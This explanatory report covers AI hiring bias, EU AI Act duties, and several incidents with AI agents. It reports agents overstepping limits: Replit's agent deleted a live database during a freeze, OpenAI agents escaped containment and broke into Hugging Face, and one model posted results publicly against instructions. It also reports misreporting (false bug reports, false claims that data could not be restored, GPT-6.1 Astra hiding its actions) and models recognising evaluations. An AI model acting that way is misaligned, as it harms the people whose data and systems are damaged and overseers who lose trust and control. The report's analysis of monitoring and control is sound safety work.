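A company can test for the bias before it uses the tool. The simplest way is to submit the same résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The three-point difference in the example would show up within a few pairs, because nothing else about the candidate changes.

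Wilson and colleagues used a similar test to set the moderate level of bias in their experiment. They gave three language models résumés with names and club memberships that signalled race, and checked which ones the models ranked in the top tenth. In the comparison between White and Black candidates, about 83% of the top-ranked résumés were from White candidates. The models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about the tools employers can buy now, but the same test would work on them.

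A system still needs testing after gender is removed from its data, because other details can stand in for a missing characteristic, as a home address can for race. Experts at a JRC workshop doubted that leaving out protected characteristics would guarantee fairness, although the JRC's own "fair" AI left them out.

Testing the tool alone is not enough either, because people can add bias of their own. The JRC's German professionals stayed biased against Italians with an AI that ignored nationality. The company therefore needs to monitor outcomes, which means counting the final decisions for each group for as long as it uses the tool. It should also record where people overrode the AI. Suppose the reviewers in the example accept all the recommended interviews and rescue 25 of the rejected applicants:

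| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the AI | 150 (30%) | 100 (20%) |
| Added by reviewers | 20 | 5 |
| Invited to interview | 170 (34%) | 105 (21%) |

The AI accounts for ten points of the 13-point gap and the reviewers for three. A company that audited only the tool would miss the reviewers' share, and one that counted only invitations wouldn't know whether to fix the tool or the reviewing. Any one of the 25 overrides might look like good judgement. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that overseers explain their overrides and that somebody review them for patterns.

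Monitoring for bias requires data on many applicants. If only 50 men and 50 women applied and the tool recommended 15 men and 10 women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance roughly three times in ten. A small employer would have to combine several years of decisions or ask the supplier for results from many customers. The problem is worse for smaller groups, such as older women from an ethnic minority, whose results could be hidden in an average for all women.

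A gap also doesn't prove discrimination, since groups of applicants may differ in their qualifications. The company could compare applicants with similar experience, or check how well recruits do in the job. In the example, a woman who just reaches 60 would have scored 63 without the bias, while a man who just reaches 60 would have scored 60 anyway. Women hired just above the threshold should therefore do slightly better in the job than men hired just above it. This check doesn't require guessing how rejected applicants would have performed, but it takes many recruits and perhaps a year or more.

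Once the company has found the cause, correcting the scores would put all 50 women back above the threshold. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study chose evenly when the advice was balanced, which also suggests that fixing the tool would do more than warning reviewers about it. If the supplier can't fix the tool, the company can stop using it.

An appeals process helps with errors that don't show up in group totals, such as software misreading the dates on one person's résumé. It is much weaker against the bias in the example, because Anna knows only that she was rejected and can't see Ben's score. If one in ten rejected women appealed, about five of the 50 wrongly rejected women would be among them, and about 45 would stay rejected even if every justified appeal succeeded. Whoever hears the appeal should read the application without seeing the AI's score, to avoid anchoring on it.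 The company should also count appeals by group, because a cluster from women just below the threshold would be a useful warning of bias.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act classes systems for recruiting and filtering candidates as high-risk, as *BiasLab* (2026) notes in a study of language models' biases on workplace questions. The Act also classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

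The JRC's warning about the generic AI was more specific than general awareness of automation bias, but it had no measurable effect. An employer could give its recruiters everything Article 14 lists and still reject Anna.

Article 10 fits this failure better because it requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. Gaudeul and colleagues want rules on fairness testing to also cover the decisions that people make with the AI's help.

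Article 4 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of AI systems and to deployers (the organisations that use them), whether or not the system is high-risk. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this duty. Organisations must now support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. An employer therefore doesn't have to show that any particular recruiter learned enough to question a score.

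The same amendment delayed the high-risk duties, including Articles 10 and 14. For hiring and lending systems, it moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Act therefore already requires employers to support their recruiters' AI literacy, but its rules on human oversight of hiring tools won't apply until December 2027. Existing laws against discrimination still apply, as does the right under EU data-protection law not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions.

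Another part of the amendment may matter more for biased recommendations. It widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Companies can't compare outcomes by ethnicity unless they know or can estimate their applicants' ethnicity, and EU data-protection law restricts the use of such information. The change could make testing by group easier, although companies would still need applicants to trust them with the data.

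## Coding agents with access to live systems at Replit and Amazon

A coding agent can delete a company's data before anyone has read its output. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, whose software builds apps from plain-language requests, deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies.

### The deletion at SaaStr

Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with the agent. The database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change. The project's instruction file also required the agent to show him every proposed change and wait for his permission, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. He says he repeated his warnings eleven times in capital letters.

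Lemkin's posts and screenshots suggest the following sequence:

1. The agent queried the database and got an empty result.
2. It ran a command that changed the database, without asking Lemkin.
3. The command reached live data, because Replit used a single database for both testing and the live app.
4. The agent told Lemkin that the data was impossible to restore.
5. Lemkin tried a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, and it worked.

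The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) adds that, according to Lemkin, the agent had already made up data and written false reports that hid bugs.

The agent attributed the deletion to panic in its messages to Lemkin. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and this agent was also wrong about the rollback. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible".

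### Why the written freeze did not hold

The freeze was only a written instruction. A coding agent's language model receives the user's instructions, the code and the results of earlier commands as one long input, and generates the next command from all of it. Telling the model not to run a command makes it less likely to generate that command, but nothing between the model and SaaStr's database checked commands against the freeze before running them.

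If the agent's login has no right to delete records, the database rejects any delete command the model generates. Withholding that permission therefore counts as an engineering control in the hierarchy of controls, while a line in an instruction file is closer to a warning sign.

An agent that obeys a written rule in 99.9% of its actions has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of breaking it at least once in 1,000 actions. Writing the rule in capitals might make breaches rarer, but even rare breaches become likely over a long enough project. Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, after the deletion, and reported that the agent broke it within seconds.

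The problem has not disappeared, though newer models may follow instructions better than the one Lemkin used. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 account of the company's coding agent, describes an internal log of similar incidents. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server. In another, it tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent pursued the user's goal but went beyond what the user had authorised.

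### What each of Replit's fixes blocks

Within 72 hours, Masad had announced separate databases for testing and live use, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's documentation on recovering data. Each change addresses a different step of the failure.

| Fix | Step it acts on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning-only mode | The agent runs a command without permission | The user has to leave the mode to get anything built |
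| Separate databases | The command reaches live data | The agent can still damage test data |
| Better restore | The data is gone | The user notices too late |
| Documentation for the agent | The agent gives wrong advice about recovery | The agent misreads the documentation |

Separating the databases is the strongest of the four measures, because it would have protected the live records even if the agent had ignored every instruction. Replit now states that the agent cannot modify the live database. When the agent needs live data, it reads from a copy it can't write to. The restriction covers only the live database that Replit manages, so a customer who stores data with another company has to set the agent's permissions there.

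The agent's work still reaches the live app when the user publishes a new version. Replit then applies any changes in the test database's structure to the live database, but first it flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the data in the column is lost. Replit has therefore replaced the agent's unlimited access with a human check, which comes when the user expects to make a decision.

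Replit introduced the planning-only mode shortly before October 2025 (Sawers, 2025, *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode*). Replit's *Plan Mode* describes it as a way to plan with the agent without changing code or data. While it is on, it should block the unauthorised command. SaaStr points out that this still doesn't enforce a freeze, because a team may want the agent to keep building while the live system stays untouched. Elsewhere, Replit tells users to ask for a plan in ordinary language, without a separate mode, and to say explicitly if they don't want the agent to carry it out. If that approach has replaced the separate mode, the safeguard is again a written instruction.

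Restoring data can undo damage but not prevent it. Replit says customers on its Core plan can return the live database to any point in the past seven days, and those on the Pro and Teams plans to any point in the past 28. Someone has to notice the damage before that period ends. A missing database is obvious, but invented records, such as the 4,000 fictional people the agent created for Lemkin, might go unnoticed for more than a week. Customers can also schedule daily backups and choose how long to keep them, though restoring one may lose up to a day of new data.

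A customer also needs to know which recovery procedure to use. According to Replit, its ordinary rollback restores the app's code but leaves the databases alone unless the user selects the test database, and restoring the live database takes a separate procedure. An agent could get this wrong again, even with the documentation. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent's claim about recovery instead of relying on it. A company would be safer still if it kept its recovery instructions where staff could find them without asking the agent, and practised a restore before it needed one.

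### Two accounts of an outage at Amazon

SaaStr was a small customer on a platform for people who may not know how to program. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, employs specialists in running live systems, but in December 2025 it had an outage that involved its own coding agent, Kiro.

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. Amazon published a rebuttal the same day. The table takes the newspaper's account from Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* and Amazon's account from its rebuttal and statements to reporters.

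| | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A 13-hour interruption | An "extremely limited" event affecting one service in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: an engineer's role was misconfigured |
| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
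| Other incidents | An AI tool had been involved in another recent outage | No second event affected AWS |

The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud computing, in a region in mainland China. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. GeekWire reports that an Amazon spokesperson later said the second incident happened in another part of the company, so the dispute is at least partly about which business the incident belonged to.

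The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. The newspaper's sources said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Amazon's spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job) had "broader permissions than expected". The spokesperson called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". If both statements are right, the engineer had too much access and Kiro inherited it.

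Amazon is right that an engineer or an ordinary script could have done the same damage with that role. But an engineer asked to fix a minor fault would probably hesitate before deleting the whole environment. Excessive permissions may do little harm for years while careful people hold them, then do much more once an agent has them. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion, so a company can fix the role before deciding whether the person or the AI was to blame.

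Kiro requests authorisation by default, but this evidently didn't prevent the outage. Neither account explains whether somebody had switched the request off or approved the action. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention", which fits either explanation.

### Peer review and training after the outage

Amazon says it added numerous safeguards after the December outage, but names only a few. They include "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems) and, according to Techzine, staff training.

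The Stack points out that Amazon did not define a peer or say whether the rule covers access by agents. It is also unclear what the peer approves. If a colleague approves only the engineer's access, she confirms that he has a good reason to work on the live system, but she may never see what the agent does there. If she approves each change before it runs, she would see a proposal to delete the environment. Only the second arrangement resembles the payment rule in which a manager has to release a particular transfer.

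The training could help if it teaches engineers to check a role's permissions before letting an agent use it. A general warning to be careful would not have been enough here, because the role was broader than expected and the engineer needed to read the list of permissions to see that. Software can check every role, flag roles that allow deletion and remove permissions that nobody uses, even when no one suspects a problem.

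### Wrong advice from an old wiki

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, and one kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, citing the Financial Times). Amazon says that none of the incidents it reviewed involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

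Here the AI tool only gave advice and an engineer made the change, so restricting the tool's permissions would not have prevented it. The failure is closer to that of the physicians who accepted wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. The engineer may have had even less chance of noticing the error, because if he had checked the wiki page, he might well have found that it supported the advice. He would have needed to check a source independent of the wiki, such as the system's current settings or a colleague who maintained the system.

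Amazon responded by updating its internal guidance, which should help if the old page was the only one out of date. The company also acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's error have a "broader impact than it should have". That suggests applying each change to a small part of the site first and stopping if errors rise, which would limit the damage whether the mistake came from an AI tool, a wiki or the engineer's memory.

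According to internal documents reported by Business Insider and cited by NDTV, an incident on 2 March gave shoppers wrong delivery times and led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to it, so this is presumably the incident with the wiki. On 5 March, after somebody changed the live system without going through the formal documentation and approval process, another outage led to 6.3 million lost orders.

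The larger loss therefore happened because a check was skipped, not because an AI gave a wrong answer. More careful reviewers could not have prevented it, since they never saw the change.

### Ninety days of extra checks

Amazon then introduced temporary rules for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those whose failure directly affects shoppers. They include ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. For 90 days, NDTV reports, engineers had to:

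- get two people to review each change
- record the change in an internal documentation and approval tool
- use an automated system that applies the company's central reliability rules.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". He also promised longer-term safeguards, some based on fixed rules and others on AI agents.

The reports disagree about whether these rules were a response to AI. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. However, Fortune also cites a CNBC report that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that the reference was removed before the meeting to discuss them.

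Amazon's denial is consistent with the 90-day rules. NDTV describes the rules as applying to changes in critical systems, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. This is probably better than a rule for AI-assisted changes, which would depend on engineers declaring that they had used AI. An engineer who had only asked an AI tool for advice might not think of the change as AI-assisted. A rule for critical systems would have covered both the incident with the wiki and the change that skipped approval.

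The rule's two reviewers may catch a mistaken change, but they would be weak protection against outdated advice if they had read the same wiki. The documentation tool gives them something to review. The automated system would do the most to prevent a repeat of 5 March, provided that it blocks any change without both approvals. If it only records that approvals are missing, an engineer in a hurry can still make the change.

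Requiring two reviewers for every change also takes a lot of engineers' time, particularly when AI helps them write more code. Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Techzine. Limiting the rule to 335 systems therefore makes sense, since reviewers who face too many changes may start approving them out of habit.

### What happens when people approve every step

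Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Coding agents are especially likely to cause it, because a single task can take dozens of commands. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before running any command or changing any file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

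A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. At that rate, rejecting 3% of approval prompts would be more than enough to stop every dangerous command if users rejected the right ones. Testing whether they do requires planting a dangerous command, much as a clinic can plant errors in drafted replies.

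Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding project set up for it. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

Testers rejected only 143 of 1,053 planted commands, or 13.6%. They rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions.

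The testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own code, because nothing of theirs was at risk. Anthropic also sells the automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. But the rate started low and fell further with each batch of prompts, as expected from approval fatigue, and developers on real projects also face long runs of harmless requests.

The study also gives a rare measurement of how much a second reviewer adds. The automatic check missed 116 commands, and people had rejected six of those. A person reviewing everything the check allowed would therefore have caught about 5% of its misses, compared with the 13.6% that people caught overall. The check and the reviewer together would have stopped 943 commands, while the check alone stopped 937. The commands that the software missed were evidently harder than average for people too, which is the problem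 of shared blind spots in the residual-risk arithmetic.

Fatigue also leads users to get rid of approval prompts, so they review fewer actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts turned off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing approvals, nearly all broad enough to allow almost any command. An organisation that counts user approval of each action as a safeguard should check how many of its users still see the prompts.

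People seem to consider larger decisions more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that most users don't approve plans by reflex, but it isn't a detection rate, because many who reject a plan probably want a different design and haven't noticed any danger. One approval for a whole plan, or one at publication as at Replit, may be more useful than 50 approvals for single commands.

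### Sandboxes and automatic screening

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the computer or the network. A mistaken deletion inside a sandbox destroys only what the sandbox contains. This protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising the command as dangerous, so it doesn't weaken when a reviewer has many commands to check. Replit's separate test database applies the same idea.

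Sandboxing limits what an agent can do, because useful work often requires access to something outside the sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the main computer breaks the isolation. An agent can't repair a live service entirely from a sandbox, but it can prepare and test the repair there before the company's normal release process applies it.

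Automatic screening lets the agent work outside a sandbox but inspects its actions first. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as an alternative to turning prompts off, and in August the company began making it the default for most plans. It works as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits within the project folder, which the user can review and undo later.
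2. A second AI model checks the remaining actions with a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check objects, the model reasons about the action more carefully and makes a final decision.
4. If the answer is still no, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a plausible but wrong justification cannot mislead the checker. Lemkin, by contrast, had to judge the state of his database partly from the agent's reports.

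Anthropic tested the first version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the unwanted ones, though with so few unwanted actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The quick check alone would have missed only 6.6% of them, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions, and users might well have turned it off after that many false alarms.

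Automatic screening also had better results than manual approval in real sessions, though this evidence is less conclusive than the experiment with testers. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic screening. Many users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

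A rough calculation shows how screening and permissions combine. Suppose a team's agents propose 10,000 commands in a month, of which ten are dangerous and eight of those ten would affect live systems. The table uses the testers' figure of 13.6% for human approval and a miss rate of 11% to 17% for screening.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands that run, of 10 |
|---|---|
| Users approve every command | 8.6 |
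| Automatic screening | 1.1–1.7 |
| Agents have no access to live systems; users approve the rest | 1.7 |
| Agents have no access to live systems; automatic screening of the rest | 0.2–0.3 |

Screening would also wrongly block about 40 harmless commands, though in most cases the agent would only have to try again. Tight permissions combined with inattentive users do about as well as screening alone. This result depends on assuming that eight of the ten commands involve live systems, but those are usually the commands a company most wants to stop.

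Screening can also catch mistakes in permissions. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up access for reading billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, but the automatic check blocked it. Otherwise, the next agent to use the account might have had much broader permissions than anyone expected, as happened at AWS.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although it found that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if the reviewer has only a few important changes to check each week and time to read them, and if the screening has already dealt with the rest.

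### What each measure can stop

The incidents at Replit and Amazon involved two kinds of failure, and a measure that prevents one can have no effect on the other. At SaaStr and AWS, an agent acted on a live system, while in Amazon's retail business a person followed bad advice from an AI tool.

| Measure | SaaStr: agent deletes live data | AWS: agent inherits too broad a role | Amazon retail: engineer follows outdated advice |
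|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits on the agent | Prevent it | Prevent it if someone has set the role correctly | No effect |
| Approval by a second person | Could prevent it if the agent has to wait | Could prevent it if the colleague sees the change itself | Could prevent it if the colleague doesn't rely on the same wiki |
| Prompt to the user | Prevents it only if he reads it | Prevents it only if she reads it | No effect |
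| Backup and restore | Recovers the data | May shorten the outage | May help reverse the change, but doesn't recover lost orders |
| Training | Can lead the user to separate the databases first | Can lead the engineer to check the role first | Can lead the engineer to check the advice elsewhere |

Permission limits come closest to fully addressing the two agent failures and need the least attention once in place, but they can be misconfigured. AWS presumably believed that it had limited the engineer's role until the outage showed otherwise. A company can test the limits safely by having someone attempt a harmless forbidden action with the agent's login and confirming that the system blocks it.

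Backups work even when nobody understands what went wrong, as long as the agent's login can't delete them. But they can't reverse everything. In another incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automatic check blocked this. If the report had been published, restoring a backup would not have made it secret again.

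Training has a smaller role, and its value depends on what the course asks people to do. Teaching developers to read every prompt would work against the habit of not reading them, which Anthropic's professional testers developed within a single session. Teaching developers to set up the work safely is more promising, because they do it once, before the agent starts, and can follow a checklist. Lemkin writes that it never occurred to SaaStr that the test and live databases might be the same, and a course could have told him to ask about this.

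## OpenAI's decision to withhold a model after safety tests

SaaStr could have restricted its coding agent, but only a model's developer can withhold the model from all customers at once. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story. Withholding a model is elimination, the top level of the hierarchy of controls.

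### Two ways in which the model got worse

OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about the model during internal testing, as Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two areas:

- It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, which OpenAI calls deception.
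- It pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this a problem of "scope authorization".

The first resembles hallucination, but the false statement is about the model's own work, which the user may have no other way to follow. The second is an autonomy failure.

Each problem makes the other more serious. For example, if an older agent oversteps in 2% of tasks and fails to report 10% of those cases, its users would not know about 2 cases in every 1,000 tasks. If a newer agent oversteps in 4% of tasks and fails to report 30% of those cases, its users would not know about 12.

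GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. That is a reason for more caution, because people will probably give a more capable agent longer tasks and check on it less.

It is hard to tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI said it "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a narrow miss, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also reports that the company considered the level of deception high. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision, but noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the information released by then did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

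### Who can stop a release

Jain explained the decision publicly, but OpenAI's leadership formally makes such decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. The advisory group therefore cannot overrule leadership, unlike the second approver of a bank transfer, who can block a payment even if the chief executive wants it sent.

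Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level unless further measures reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, along with foreseeable conditions that could invalidate the reasoning. Few plans require a record of such conditions, which gives later reviewers something specific to check.

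However, the rule covers risks of severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that misreports its work would usually do far less harm. The framework has a "loss of control" category that mentions deception and unauthorised action, but its tiers mostly describe what a model can do, so a model could deceive users twice as often and stay in the same tier. OpenAI also calls most of these tiers exploratory.

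OpenAI therefore seems to have held GPT-6.1 Astra to a stricter standard than this rule required. That is to its credit, but if outsiders can't see the standard, the company could lower it under commercial pressure without anyone noticing.

### What was different in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In between, it described stronger barriers around models in training and closer monitoring of their use inside the company. These changes reduce the danger from a misbehaving model without making the model more honest.

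The best evidence that the newer model had overcome the two problems would be a comparison of both models on the same tests, followed by new tests that OpenAI had not used while fixing the problems. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the underlying cause in place.

### Five layers and the failures they address

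OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives an overview of the company's safeguards for research, internal use, release to customers and incident response. The table lists these safeguards and the release rule, along with the failures each could plausibly address.

| Layer | Failure it addresses | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Autonomy failures and an agent's false reports about its work | Failures that appear only in longer or unfamiliar tasks |
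| Release criteria | Failures that the tests have found | Harm inside the company |
| Limits on research and internal use | Autonomy failures before release | A weakness in the barrier |
| Monitoring | Autonomy failures in progress | Actions that look harmless or finish quickly |
| Incident response | Any failure that someone has noticed | Harm that nobody can reverse |

For released models, OpenAI also has safeguards against misuse, which could include requests for phishing messages. These safeguards do little about automation bias or unfair hiring scores, so a company that uses the model to rank applicants still has to count its decisions for each group of applicants.

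The limits on research rely on isolation, as do the sandboxes that protect live systems from coding agents. Models train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

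That is fast, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or a program gives the order. An agent that runs a command every five seconds would run seven more before it stopped. If nobody noticed the problem for an hour, it would already have run 720 commands before the order. Detecting the problem sooner would therefore usually reduce the damage more than stopping the agent faster.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated detection, followed by human response. The company tests these layers on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current activity.

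### Harm before any release

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July 2026 the company's agents escaped their intended limits during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Withholding the models from release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing them. Testing for dangerous abilities also carries risk, since a developer may have to relax a model's safeguards to find out what it can do.

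OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, August 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names three areas of work: more secure research environments, alignment research, and wider monitoring of models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before acting). The company said it also slowed down because of early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability.

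In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level of the company's Preparedness Framework, which means it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of a model at this level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so a check at release comes too late.

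OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes an earlier check, in which developers would have to document why any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) is safe before continuing it. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for these documents to become as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power. The company published the proposal on the day its decision to withhold the model became public.

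In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the offline training environments and a test in which the company's strongest models tried to break out of them. The models found several weaknesses. Having models attack a barrier tests it better than reviewing its design does, though it can reveal only weaknesses that those models can find.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's later improvements show that stronger containment was possible, but not that the company should have known in July that it was needed. OpenAI's earlier experience with another model is more relevant to what it should have known.

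### Failures that the tests did not include

That model could work on a problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, it did things that the company's existing tests had not covered, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one case, it was told to share some results only on an internal channel, but it got around a restriction and posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the results and used them in their own work.

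OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that examines a whole task as it unfolds and can pause it. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. This result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because OpenAI had used such failures to design the safeguards. As of 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious breach since the restoration.

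The experience suggests why a model can pass its tests and still fail in use. Suppose an agent oversteps once in every 1,000 actions, at random. A test of 30 actions would reveal this only 3% of the time, while a session of 2,000 actions would include at least one failure 86% of the time. Longer tests help, but they cost more, so a developer can run fewer.

A model that completes 1,000 realistic test sessions without a serious failure could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million customer sessions. A gradual release, first to a small group under close monitoring, can uncover some of these failures before the model reaches everyone.

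Testing AI agents separately can also miss how they behave as a group. Baronchelli says his research shows that the size of a group can change how the agents in it behave.

### When a model recognises a test

A test is also less informative if the model behaves better because it detects the test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

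This makes a good result harder to interpret, though it does not establish that Mythos 5.2 would behave worse elsewhere, and the figure doesn't apply to OpenAI's models. A bad result is easier to trust, because a model that behaves better in tests would produce false passes rather than false failures. OpenAI's tests therefore probably gave stronger evidence for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra than they could have given for releasing it.

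Developers can look for signs of this in a model's chain of thought, but the institute also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's wider monitoring of chains of thought may become less useful as its models become more capable. Monitoring what a model does in ordinary use avoids some of the problem, since the model is less likely to treat the situation as a test.

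### Staff who object

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns. The company's governance framework lists employee escalation, automated monitoring and user reports as ways to detect incidents. Employees can notice problems that model tests don't measure, such as a deadline that leaves too little time for testing or a safety report that omits an awkward result.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Its decision to withhold the model supports the claim about slowing down, but one case isn't enough to tell whether staff concerns usually get a fair hearing. Robinson was unusually well placed to see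 how the company documents safety, though outsiders would find it difficult to check his judgement of its whole culture.

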